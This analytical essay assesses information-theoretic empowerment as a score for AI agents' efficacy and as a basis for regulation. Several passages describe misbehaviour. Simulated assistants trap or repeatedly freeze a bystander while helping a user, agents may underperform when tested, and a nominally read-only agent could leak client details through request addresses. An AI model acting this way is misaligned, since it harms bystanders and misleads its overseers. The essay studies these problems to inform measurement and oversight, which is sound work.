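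The best way for each agent to spread its power depends on how the others spread theirs. The method therefore repeats the water-filling calculation for each agent in turn until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own spread. Each agent then takes the action that leads to the state where its own empowerment is highest.

The first test used two pendulums with a motor at each hinge and an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent's outcome variable was the angle of its own pendulum. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum usually swung upright and held the weaker one back through the tendon. When the motors were similar in strength and both strong enough, the two pendulums could stand upright together, though each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum.

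The researchers next made the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand pendulum then stood upright at a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not have done so alone.

The second test used a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the same way as their neighbours. With no other control, the flock settled on a single heading and average empowerment fell, because each agent had little control over its own direction. When the agents could also steer to maximise their own empowerment, they formed two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a flock of 100 where all the other agents maximised one leader's empowerment, the followers lined up with one another and the leader moved in the opposite direction.

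These values probably understate what an agent could do if it could predict its neighbours' actions. The calculation treats those actions as random noise, although in the simulation each neighbour picks its best action by a fixed rule. The scores also leave out influence over others, because each agent's outcome variable covers only its own angle or heading. For example, a strong pendulum's score does not directly include its ability to hold the weak one down. Shah and colleagues leave influence over others to future work, but it may be what an assessor most wants to know about.

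### Assistants that raise a person's empowerment

The pendulum could help its partner without information about the partner's goals. Researchers have tried the same idea with assistants for people, since working out someone's goals is difficult and mistakes can do harm. According to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), a 2016 project combined the empowerment of several simulated agents to produce both supportive and antagonistic behaviour. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed empowerment as a general guide for robots that work with people. They wanted it to serve a similar purpose to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, including protecting both the person and the robot.

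In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained an assistant to help people with a simulated remote-control task. Calculating empowerment was too slow for this, so they substituted the spread of the states that random actions would lead to. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* argues that a wide spread doesn't necessarily help people reach the states they want. It instead uses the person's effective empowerment, which an assistant can learn to estimate from experience.

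In 2025, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applied this approach to language models that suggest code. The assistant learns to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. To create training examples, the researchers took a partly written program and found the longest continuation whose total probability, according to a language model, stayed above a threshold. The programs came from another language model's attempts at 4,138 programming questions, so the method needed no human feedback.

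With simulated programmers, this training raised the success rate by an average of 192% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Eighteen people also tried the assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit. Fourteen preferred the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other version's, and deleted less of the code they had accepted.

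The user study is only weak evidence for empowerment as an objective. The trained assistant made about a third fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so people may have liked it because it interrupted them less. The study did not measure how much empowerment the programmers gained. The two tests also used very different probability thresholds, about 80% for the simulated programmers and 6% for the real ones.

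### When helping the user costs a bystander

Each of these assistants had one person to help, but most workplaces contain other people too. An assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager leaves the manager's colleagues with fewer choices, even if it knows nothing about them. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5-by-5 grid.

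The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, which moved to another cell when they reached it. Boxes and walls could block their way. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither kind received a reward or penalty for what happened to the bystander.

After training, the researchers added up the bystander's effective empowerment over 50 steps, giving later steps slightly less weight. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this total was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 generated layouts for each set of abilities.

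| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two training objectives gave clearly different results only for the assistants that could move any box. More ability did not always make things worse for the bystander, perhaps because an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in anyone else's way.

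Yang and colleagues also examined some of the worst layouts. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so repeatedly when it tried to move near the user.

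The researchers suggest that goal-inferring assistants froze the bystander because they treated its movements as interference. They think assistants trained on empowerment had less reason to freeze it because their calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random. But in the experiment with the discs, a neighbour that moved at random lowered empowerment, so freezing a bystander who might get in the user's way should still raise the user's score. The comparison with a random assistant may also explain the result. A random assistant with the freezing ability will sometimes freeze the bystander too, so a trained assistant can look harmless by doing it less often.

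It is also hard to tell how serious the losses were, because Yang and colleagues report how often the bystander lost empowerment but not the average loss in bits, and their definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would produce a rate of around 50%, so most of the figures in the table do not show a general tendency to disempower, though the 96% figure does. The layouts were also atypical. The generator placed boxes around the user and tried to keep the other boxes off the bystander's path, so the assistant had a reason to move boxes and the bystander had empowerment to lose.

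The estimates also measure something narrower than the definition. To calculate effective empowerment, the program varied one action by the bystander, then had everyone, including the assistant, move at random for two more steps and recorded where the bystander ended up. The result mostly reflects where the boxes and agents are at that moment, so it could miss an assistant that leaves a path open but blocks it whenever the bystander approaches.

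As a possible remedy, they trained the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's effective empowerment. They tested this in 110 new layouts where agents had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant trained on the user's empowerment alone disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward overall, but the user earned less.

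A sum can still favour an assistant that takes everything from one person. If two people have 1 bit each, an assistant could raise the total from 2 to 10 by giving one person 10 bits and the other none. Heitzig and Potham propose a different way to combine people's power, using their goal-based measure I for each person:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum covers everyone affected, and a higher ξ gives more protection to people with little power. With ξ set to 1, the assistant would reject a change that took two people from 1 bit each to 10 bits for one and none for the other, because P would fall from 0 to slightly below 0. With ξ set to 2, no gain to three others who started with 1 bit each could justify taking one person's last bit. Heitzig and Potham have analysed this only in small theoretical models. Like the joint objective, it would require the assistant to know who is affected and what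 they can do, and it is unlikely to know this about strangers.

### Influence through readers

In what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a mediated environment, an AI agent's text influences a reader's decision, and that decision influences the world. Information can be lost along this chain but not gained, so the stage that carries the least limits the whole chain. If the reader's only choice is whether to buy a share, at most 1 bit of influence gets through, however long the message is. Capdepuy and colleagues similarly call the environment a "choke point" because all information from an agent's actions must pass through it to reach any sensor.

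An adviser's empowerment also depends on how far the reader trusts it. Suppose a reader buys with probability 60% after advice to buy and 40% after advice not to. The adviser then has 0.029 bits of empowerment over the purchase. If the reader comes to follow the advice 90% of the time, this rises to 0.531 bits, although the adviser and its text are unchanged.

To estimate this channel, an assessor would have to record what the reader saw, what the reader did afterwards and what happened as a result, possibly weeks later. They would also have to separate the effects of the advice from those of other causes. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), which proposes a design for AI systems that support people over long periods, models a person's next state as depending on the agent's actions, the person's own actions, their circumstances and outside influences. The proposed system would record its interventions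 and their outcomes, which is the kind of data an assessor would need.

Even a complete record might mislead if the adviser fits its advice to the reader. If it tells people to buy when they already want to, it will appear to have a lot of influence. The best solution is to vary the advice at random and compare what readers do. This raises problems of consent when the choice matters, while a harmless test, such as changing the order of two equally good options, would measure influence only over minor choices.

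An agent's own logs usually don't record what people do with its advice. A chatbot's log ends with the conversation, so an estimator such as EELMA, which uses later text as the outcome, would measure how the advice affects the reader's next message. One reader might write that they will sell their shares and then keep them, while another might sell without replying or pass the advice to a colleague who sells. The log could therefore show influence where there was none and miss most of the influence that matters.

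### Many copies of one agent

When a company runs thousands of copies of the same agent, adding up their individual scores gives their combined influence only if the copies affect separate things. Two agents that each control their own lamp have 1 bit each and 2 bits together. With the staircase lamp, which both agents' switches control, each agent has 1 bit if it can see the other's switch and none if the other's switch is random and hidden. Their scores therefore add up to either 2 bits or 0, but together they have 1 bit because there is only one lamp.

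Copies that coordinate can have more influence than the sum of their individual scores. In another of Capdepuy and colleagues' examples, two agents in effect vote on an outcome, and chance decides if they disagree. If each agent treats the other's vote as a coin toss, its vote carries 0.19 bits of information about the outcome, so the scores add up to 0.38. When the agents choose independently, the two votes considered together can carry 0.5 bits. If the agents agree beforehand to vote the same way, they fully control the outcome and have 1 bit.

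The researchers sampled a space of about 1.5 million simple channels for two agents and found none in which coordination more than doubled the capacity. The gain was often much smaller. When two agents in a row of cells could block each other, coordinating their moves added less than 0.1 bits.

Copies of one model could coordinate without exchanging messages, since the same model with the same instructions will tend to make the same decision. Suppose 1,000 copies each advise a different reader, and every reader responds to advice with the 60% and 40% probabilities above. Each copy has 0.029 bits of empowerment, so together they have 29 bits if somebody can choose each copy's advice separately. If all the copies read the same news and give the same advice, they can only all say "buy" or all say "don't buy", so their total empowerment is at most 1 bit. Switching them all from "don't buy" to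 "buy" still raises the expected number of buyers from 400 to 600.

An assessor would therefore have to treat the copies as a single agent, with all their actions as the input and a shared outcome, such as total purchases, as the output. One copy's log would not be enough, because one small order barely moves a share price. The calculation could also be very large, because copies that trade in the same market all affect the same prices, however far apart their computers are. In the flock, by contrast, influence between agents almost disappeared with distance, so Shah and colleagues could have ignored most pairs.

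## Can empowerment fill in the proposed levels of efficacy?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their levels of impact in words, so two assessors could easily put the same agent on different levels. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment as one way to make the levels numerical. They describe an impact variable, η (the Greek letter eta), which runs from 0 to 1 and represents an agent's theoretical ability to influence its environment. They divide its range as follows:

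| Level of impact | η |
|---|---|
| Observation only | close to 0 |
| Constrained (minor) | above 0 and below 0.33 |
| Intermediate | from 0.33 to just below 0.67 |
| Comprehensive | from 0.67 to 1 |

The footnote attributes η to the work of Klyubin and colleagues, but it appears in neither of the two 2005 papers that introduced empowerment. Both measure empowerment in bits, with no fixed upper limit. The closest they come to a 0-to-1 scale is the shading on the first paper's maps, where darker cells have more empowerment. The researchers scaled each map separately, so the darkest cell on the one-step map of the maze has 2.32 bits, while the lightest cell on the five-step map has 3.46.

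Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published their framework in *Nature* in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), this version keeps the efficacy matrix but offers no operational measures, and it leaves how to measure efficacy as empowerment to future work. The cut-offs are therefore best treated as a sketch. To apply them, an assessor first has to convert empowerment from bits to a number between 0 and 1.

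### What should the score be divided by?

Empowerment has two simple upper limits, the logarithm of the number of action sequences and the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. An assessor could divide empowerment by either limit. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a grid of 100 by 100 cells, has the usual five actions (four moves and staying put), and the outcome is its final position. Its action limit is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, for each step, and its outcome limit is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits.

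| Horizon | Empowerment | Divided by action limit | Divided by outcome limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.32 bits | 1.00 (comprehensive) | 0.17 (constrained) |
| 5 steps | 5.93 bits | 0.51 (intermediate) | 0.45 (intermediate) |
| 20 steps | 9.72 bits | 0.21 (constrained) | 0.73 (comprehensive) |

As the horizon grows, the same agent falls from the top class to the bottom on one calculation and rises from the bottom to the top on the other. Each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by five, but the number of reachable cells grows much more slowly and the grid stays the same size. Dividing by whichever limit is lower, since that is the one that constrains the result, gives scores of 1.00, 0.51 and 0.73, so the agent still drops a class and then regains it.

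The first calculation mainly measures how little an agent's actions duplicate one another. Jung and colleagues note that empowerment reaches its maximum whenever every action leads to a different state. An agent with one switch and one lamp therefore scores 1.00. If a developer gave the grid agent five identical copies of each action, its one-step score would fall from 1.00 to 0.50, although the agent could still do the same things.

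The second calculation depends on how much of the world the assessor includes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give controllers of critical infrastructure as an example of E.5, the highest efficacy level. If the outcome variable is whether a city has electricity, an agent with the city's only switch has 1 bit of empowerment out of a possible 1, so it has comprehensive impact in a physical environment and is rated E.5. If the assessor also records three independent yes-or-no facts about the city that the switch doesn't affect, the maximum rises to 4 bits. The agent still has 1 bit, so its ratio falls to 0.25, which makes its impact constrained and its efficacy E.3.

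The method would not settle how to rate AlphaGo either. A Go player can place the first stone on any of 361 points, and each choice gives a different board, so the player has 8.5 bits of empowerment over the board after one move. Dividing by the action limit gives a score of 1.00. Each point can be empty, black or white, so the outcome limit is 361 log₂ 3, or 572 bits, and dividing by that gives 0.01. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate AlphaGo low, which matches the second score, but they do so because AlphaGo cannot change the rules of the game, which neither score measures.

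### Equal thirds of a logarithm

Empowerment is a logarithm, so equal steps in η correspond to very unequal steps in the number of outcomes an agent can choose between. On the grid of 10,000 cells, an agent counts as intermediate if it can reach at least 21 cells and as comprehensive if it can reach at least 479. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe comprehensive impact as approaching full control of the environment, but an agent could qualify as comprehensive here without being able to reach 95% of the grid. In an environment with a trillion states, it would qualify by being able to reach only about 0.01% of them.

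A logarithmic scale makes more sense when the environment consists of independent parts. An agent that controls ten lamps out of twenty scores 0.5, which seems right, although it can produce only 1,024 of about a million patterns. Each third of the scale then corresponds to a third of the lamps. This works only if the parts are also equally important, and few real environments meet both conditions.

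Measurement precision can also change the class. Suppose a motor can stop a slider anywhere within one sixteenth of its track. An assessor divides the track into equal intervals and records which interval the slider stops in.

| Intervals on the track | Intervals within reach | η (outcome limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| 16,384 | 1,024 | 10/14 = 0.71 |

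More precise measurements thus take the motor from constrained to comprehensive impact, although it still controls only a sixteenth of the track.

Rankings are more robust. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on training mobile agents to act safely, considers a system with no randomness of its own and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε to its outcome. For small ε, the empowerment in nats is

E ≈ max h − ln(ε√(2πe))

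where h measures how widely the agent can spread its outcomes from its present state. The second term is the same in every state. Halving ε therefore adds 1 bit everywhere, and the states with the most empowerment stay the same. An agent choosing where to go can ignore the added bit, but an assessor with fixed cut-offs can't.

### An agent that only reads

An agent that can only observe can still have high empowerment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect its empowerment to approach zero because it can't modify its environment, but in the same footnote they define empowerment as the capacity to influence future sensory inputs, which an agent can do by choosing what to observe. For example, an agent that can open any of 16 pages in an archive, but can't edit them, gets a different observation from each choice, so it has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment. That is the most its actions or its observations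 allow, so η is 1.00 on either calculation, the highest possible score, even though the agent belongs on the lowest level. A security camera would score zero if it were fixed, but not if it could turn to look at different things.

This follows from the original definition, which counts only what the agent itself perceives. So an AI agent that could delete a company's files but never saw any effect of doing so would have no empowerment over them.

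An assessor can fix both cases by using the contents of the archive as the outcome variable instead of the page on the agent's screen. An agent that can only read then has exactly 0 bits of empowerment, and one that can edit or delete pages has more, whether or not it sees the result.

The assessor still has to decide what counts as part of the environment. Opening a page usually adds an entry to the server's log, so even the reader has up to 4 bits of influence over the log. On the open web, an agent that can request any address can put a client's details into the address and so send them to whoever runs the server. This agent might be listed as read-only, but an empowerment calculation that included outside servers' logs would show that it can send information out.

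### Does control stay separate from consequence?

With a suitable outcome variable, empowerment could perhaps measure the control part of efficacy, with the type of environment supplying the consequence part. This division seems natural because empowerment does not measure how much an outcome matters, so combining the two is unlikely to count consequence twice.

Empowerment might also help keep efficacy separate from the other dimensions of an agent. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how somebody has configured it, not on which tools it has. Goal complexity depends on the agent's memory, how much text it can take in at once and how well the underlying model chooses its next steps. Empowerment calculated from permissions alone leaves out the model's skill. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel might want to include some of that skill, though, because they say that efficacy depends partly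 on an agent's capabilities.

The two parts of efficacy are harder to separate when a person stands between the agent and the world, because that person determines the type of environment and also affects the agent's empowerment. The adviser whose reader buys 60% of the time after advice to buy, and 40% of the time otherwise, has 0.029 bits of empowerment over the purchase. With two possible outcomes, η is 0.03, so the adviser has constrained impact in a mediated environment and scores E.2. If an agent sends the order to the broker itself, η rises to 1.00, which moves the control score from the bottom class to the top. If the assessor also moves the agent to a more consequential type of environment because no person stands in between, removing the reader counts twice.

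An assessor could avoid this by measuring control before the reader responds, with the text on the screen as the outcome variable. But then any chatbot that can produce any text has an η of 1.00 and scores E.4, for comprehensive impact in a mediated environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 only E.2.

It would probably be better to measure control after the reader has acted, and to let the second part describe only what is at stake, such as how much money is in the account. "Mediated" describes how an agent affects the world, which the channel already includes. This change would replace the three types of environment, so empowerment can't simply be inserted into the existing matrix.

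Even then, the assessor would need separate measures of how large and how lasting an agent's effects are, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of impact refer to both.

### Bits as a guide to governance

*Active Inference* proposes a different use for the scale. It divides agents into three classes by their empowerment and matches each class with the kinds of control that it expects to work:

- An agent with 0 bits responds only to external controls, such as physical barriers.
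- An agent with some empowerment, but less than the maximum, responds to direct external controls and to attempts to shape its preferences.
- An agent with the maximum needs "internalist" governance, which means social norms or other influences that work through the agent's own model of the world and its preferences.

The general recommendation is that governance must shift from external control to internal influence as empowerment increases. The supporting evidence is the T-maze simulation, which calculated the agent's empowerment but tested none of these controls.

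The classes also change too quickly to guide policy. The agent in the simplified maze starts with 1 bit, in the middle class. A single move can take it to the top class, if it visits the cue, or to the bottom class, if it enters an arm and gets stuck, while its preferences and way of making decisions stay the same. With the standard encoding of observations, it would be in the top class before it moved. A simple timer that can turn a lamp on or off would also be in the top class, since it has 1 bit, the most that two actions allow, but a timer can't respond to social norms.

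External control can also reduce an agent's empowerment at any level. After the agent in the maze has seen the cue, closing off one of its three options lowers its empowerment from 1.585 bits to 1 bit, however sophisticated the agent is. The recommendation would be more plausible if highly empowered agents tended to find ways around barriers, but an accurate calculation of objective empowerment should already include any such ways, and blocking them would lower the result. Whether someone can influence an agent through norms or training depends on how the agent learns and makes decisions, which can't be determined by counting its options.

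### Empowerment per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, divide empowerment by energy. They want to compare how efficiently physical agents, such as robots, turn energy into control over their surroundings. Their measure, which they also write with the letter η, is the largest possible ratio of mutual information to average energy cost:

η = max [I(A;O) / average cost], taken over all probability distributions on the actions

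Here A is the sequence of actions and O is the later observation.

This ratio can grow without limit if some actions use no energy. Suppose flipping a lamp's switch uses 1 joule and leaving it alone uses none. An agent that flips it half the time gets 1 bit for an average of 0.5 joules, or 2 bits per joule. If it flips the switch only once in a hundred trials, the mutual information falls to 0.081 bits, but the average energy use falls to 0.01 joules, so the ratio rises to about 8 bits per joule. The ratio keeps rising as flips become rarer. But if the equipment also uses 1 joule per trial whatever the agent does, the best possible ratio is only 0.69 bits per joule.

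Takahashi and Hayashi recommend counting all the energy the agent uses during a trial, including the energy for sensing and computing. They also prefer a curve to a single ratio, showing the most empowerment the agent can have within each energy budget. For the lamp without the constant energy use, the curve reaches 0.469 bits at an average of 0.1 joules and 1 bit at 0.5 joules, then stays flat. They emphasise that even these results are meaningful only for comparisons on the same benchmark, under the same conventions.

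Energy is a poor basis for an efficacy scale. Two agents that can make the same payments have the same influence over the money, even if one uses ten times as much electricity. The idea of a budget is more useful, because an assessor could set it in other units and calculate, for example, how much an agent can influence with $100 or with ten minutes before a person checks its work.

### What a usable scale would have to specify

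Takahashi and Hayashi's checklist for reporting results is a good starting point. Researchers who follow it state, among other things, the horizon, how precisely they record outcomes, how they reset the system between trials and how they estimate empowerment. For an AI agent, the assessor would also have to state the outcome variable, the permitted actions, the starting situation, whether the agent can react to what it observes, and how they expect the people around it to behave.

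It would be simplest to leave the result in bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* does this to compare empowerment with log₂ N, the uncertainty about which of N equally likely goals someone has. The same comparison could give an assessor's numbers a concrete meaning. For example, an agent needs log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of empowerment over which account ends up empty to be able to empty any one of 1,000 accounts it chooses. An agent with fewer bits can't do this reliably for every account. It might still be able to empty one particular account, since that takes only 1 bit, so a low number doesn't show that an agent is safe.

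The boundaries between levels also need a justification. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy levels from a standard for self-driving vehicles, in which the boundaries mark changes in what the driver has to do. For example, the driver must stay engaged at one level but only has to be ready to take over at the next. Efficacy levels could similarly mark the points where an agent needs different safeguards, such as when it becomes able to move money out of a customer's account, but an η of 0.33 doesn't correspond to any such point.

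Reporting empowerment separately for each important outcome would make such points easier to see. Suppose a trading agent can put a customer's whole account into any one of 100 shares. It has 6.6 bits of empowerment over what the account holds and 0 bits over payments to other people. If the customer then lets it decide whether to make one particular payment, its empowerment over payments rises to 1 bit. A combined score would rise from 6.6 to 7.6 bits, the same increase as if the agent had been given another 100 shares to choose from instead.

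## Could a regulator use an empowerment score?

An empowerment score that triggered legal duties would have to meet a higher standard than one in a research paper, because companies could lose money over it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company facing such a fine would question every step in the score's calculation.

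A regulatory metric should track the risk the rule addresses. Two competent teams should get nearly the same result for the same system, and equal results for different systems should mean roughly the same thing. Companies shouldn't be able to lower the score without lowering the risk. Measurement has to be practical for every system under the rule, and the regulator needs a good reason for choosing the score at which duties begin. As a general score, empowerment falls short on all of these, but it does better when one assessor compares versions of the same system.

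### A score for a deployment

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a single model's profile can vary hugely with its environment and the tools that developers attach to it. For example, a model has no empowerment over a customer's bank account until the customer gives it access. An empowerment score therefore applies to a deployment, meaning a particular model with its tools, permissions and setting, including the people who deal with the agent.

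*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an AI system that performed very differently in two settings. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, and the business lost money. A later version, with improved models and a second agent acting as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Nobody measured empowerment in either place, but a test result from Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to what happened at the *Journal*.

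Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act rests on the assumption that AI systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once a company deploys them. They expect rules built around individual models or systems to miss many risks that come from how people deploy agents. A rule based on empowerment would cover the deployment itself, but the score would go out of date whenever somebody changed the model, a tool or a permission. The model's developer often won't know which tools its customers have connected, so the customers would probably have to arrange the assessment.

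### Do equal scores mean equal risk?

Suppose a regulator set a limit of 5 bits. An agent that can send any one of 33 harmless email templates would exceed it, since log₂ 33 is about 5.04. An agent that can either delete a company's only backups or leave them alone has 1 bit and would pass. The regulator could ask for separate scores for payments, deleted records and messages to outsiders, so that a large choice of emails wouldn't outweigh control over the backups. It would still need separate information on how much harm each outcome could do, including to bystanders.

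In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a good y-axis, meaning a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement. Empowerment has a uniform unit, because each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes an agent can reliably choose between. But the unit is uniform only in information, so going from two possible recipients of a payment to four adds 1 bit, just as going from two fonts to four does.

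Whether different teams get the same empowerment score depends partly on the method they use. If two teams calculate empowerment exactly for the same small simulation, with the same specification, they should get the same score. Estimates from neural networks also depend on the training data, the settings and chance. A regulator would want several teams to assess the same deployment independently and get similar scores, but nobody appears to have published such a test for language-model agents.

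The uncertainty can be large even for a more established measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about eleven times the bottom. If an empowerment score had a similarly wide interval, a legal threshold would often fall inside it, and the regulator would have to decide in advance which end of the interval counts.

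### How a log can hide nine bits

An agent that can change ten independent on/off settings in one step can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns. If the log records each setting separately, the agent's empowerment score is 10 bits. If the log records only whether anything changed, there are two possible outcomes and the score is 1 bit. A company could therefore meet a 5-bit limit by switching to the less detailed log, without reducing what the agent can do.

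The effect on effective empowerment can be even larger. If the agent chooses all 1,024 patterns equally often, "unchanged" will appear in the shorter log only about once in a thousand trials. Almost every entry is then the same, so the score is 0.011 bits.

Changing the log isn't the only trick available:

- The company could divide the ten settings among ten agents. Each would have 1 bit and pass, although together they could still produce all 1,024 patterns.
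- It could choose a short horizon. An agent that schedules a payment for Monday has no empowerment over the account balance if the assessment ends on Friday.
- It could make a tool less reliable. If a payment tool fails one time in four, the agent's empowerment over whether the payment goes through falls from 1 bit to 0.56, but it can still send the money three times out of four, and it can try again after a failure.

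A regulator could close these gaps by prescribing the outcome variable, the level of detail, the horizon and which agents to assess together. It would also need access to the original records, because nobody can recover the ten settings from a log that records only "changed". The rules would have to differ between industries. For a trading agent, the important record might be completed orders, while for a coding agent it might be the files and live systems that the agent has altered. Honest companies would also need these rules, since they could easily choose different logs for ordinary engineering reasons.

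### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

Empowerment estimates from experience are usually too low, which is a serious problem for a regulator who wants to approve systems with low scores. Every agent would pass a 5-bit limit if the regulator accepted an estimator whose output can never exceed 3 bits.

A rule that rewarded low scores would also reward poor testing, because the company that made the least effort to discover what its agent could do would tend to get the lowest score. An agent may also perform below its ability when tested, a possibility that METR's *Progress Report* (2025) considers for GPT-5.

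To show that an agent's influence is small, an assessor needs an upper bound, which access controls can sometimes provide. Suppose an agent can affect the outside world only through a broker's software, which accepts at most one order a day, at a fixed time. Each order must buy or sell a fixed amount of one of four shares. Counting the choice to do nothing, the agent has nine options, so its empowerment over anything outside can't exceed log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits a day, however capable the model is. Over five trading days, the limit is about 15.8 bits.

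This limit comes from the broker's software and doesn't require testing the agent. But it holds only if the agent has no other route to the outside world and the software has no flaw the agent could exploit. A security engineer would have to check both conditions, and the resulting number still wouldn't measure the size of the orders.

### The cost of testing every deployment

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some idea of how much work careful testing takes. An evaluation requires about 1,000 runs, six per task. In theory the runs could finish in about a day, but infrastructure failures, broken tasks and checks for cheating usually extend this to at least one or two weeks. METR doesn't have the capacity to evaluate every notable model.

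METR evaluates models, and there are far fewer models than deployments. If 500 companies each gave the same model different tools, a team that needed a week to assess each deployment would take nearly ten years to finish. Song and colleagues' estimator for language-model agents takes little extra effort to train once the runs are collected, but somebody still has to build a safe copy of each company's systems and collect those runs. Exact calculations on a simplified model of each deployment would take less work, but an engineer would first have to show that the simplification includes the important outcomes.

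Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the technical expertise and money to govern agents effectively even under current law. A requirement to measure empowerment in every deployment would take more of both. It would be more realistic to require it only for a small number of deployments with access to, for example, power grids or payment systems.

The regulator would also have to justify its threshold. Cut-offs at thirds of a 0-to-1 scale don't correspond to any known change in risk, and no published record of incidents shows whether harm becomes more likely above 5 bits or 50. A threshold of zero is easier to justify for a specific outcome. The regulator could require that a customer-service agent have no influence over whether a customer's records are deleted, but the company would have to demonstrate this through its access controls, because no estimate from experience could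 prove it.

### Compute, time horizons and permissions

No regulator appears to have adopted empowerment as a legal measure. The alternatives already in use or under discussion differ in how they would treat the financial adviser that gains permission to place trades:

| Measure | What it describes | Change when the adviser can trade |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of arithmetic operations used to train the model | None |
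| Time horizon | Difficulty of the tasks that the model can complete | None |
| List of permissions | What the agent may read and change | A new entry |
| Empowerment over a purchase | How far the agent controls whether it happens | For example, from 0.03 bits to 1 bit |

The 0.03 bits is the earlier figure for an adviser whose reader follows its advice 60% of the time.

Training compute is the measure with legal force. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). A model that took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so counts as a model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties (European Commission, *Article 51*, consolidated text of July 2026). The Commission can also put a model in this category by its own decision.

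A compute threshold is easy to apply, produces one number per model and gives developers a good idea before training whether the rule will apply. But compute is only loosely related to what a model can do. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that an efficient model could have more dangerous capabilities than an inefficient one just above the threshold. The threshold also becomes outdated quickly. MLex reported in August 2025 that France and Germany wanted to raise it, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and letting companies rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

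Article 51 leaves some room for other measures, because it allows the classification to rest on suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, and the Commission can add to these as technology changes. Under the Act, autonomy and access to tools may also affect systemic risk, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Empowerment would still be an awkward addition, because Article 51 classifies models and an empowerment score describes a deployment. The Act's separate "high-risk" category covers systems, but it depends mainly on their intended use, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents won't automatically fall into it. The duties for that category start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

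Time horizons are closer to a measure of competence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced them. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, record how often a model succeeds at each, and fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Non-specialists can understand this more easily than a score in bits, but a regulator can't learn from it whether the agent has a broker's password.

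METR's time horizon measure has problems that an empowerment score would probably share. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, so a single number doesn't describe a model's general ability. The test can also become unreliable for very capable models. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks, and it has since said that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR trusts the long-run trend more than any one model's value, because consistent errors matter less when every model takes the same test.

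A 50% success rate is also the wrong threshold for many safety rules, since a regulator may care about a failure that happens once in a hundred attempts. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. Empowerment has a similar weakness, because a rare but disastrous outcome hardly changes the score in bits.

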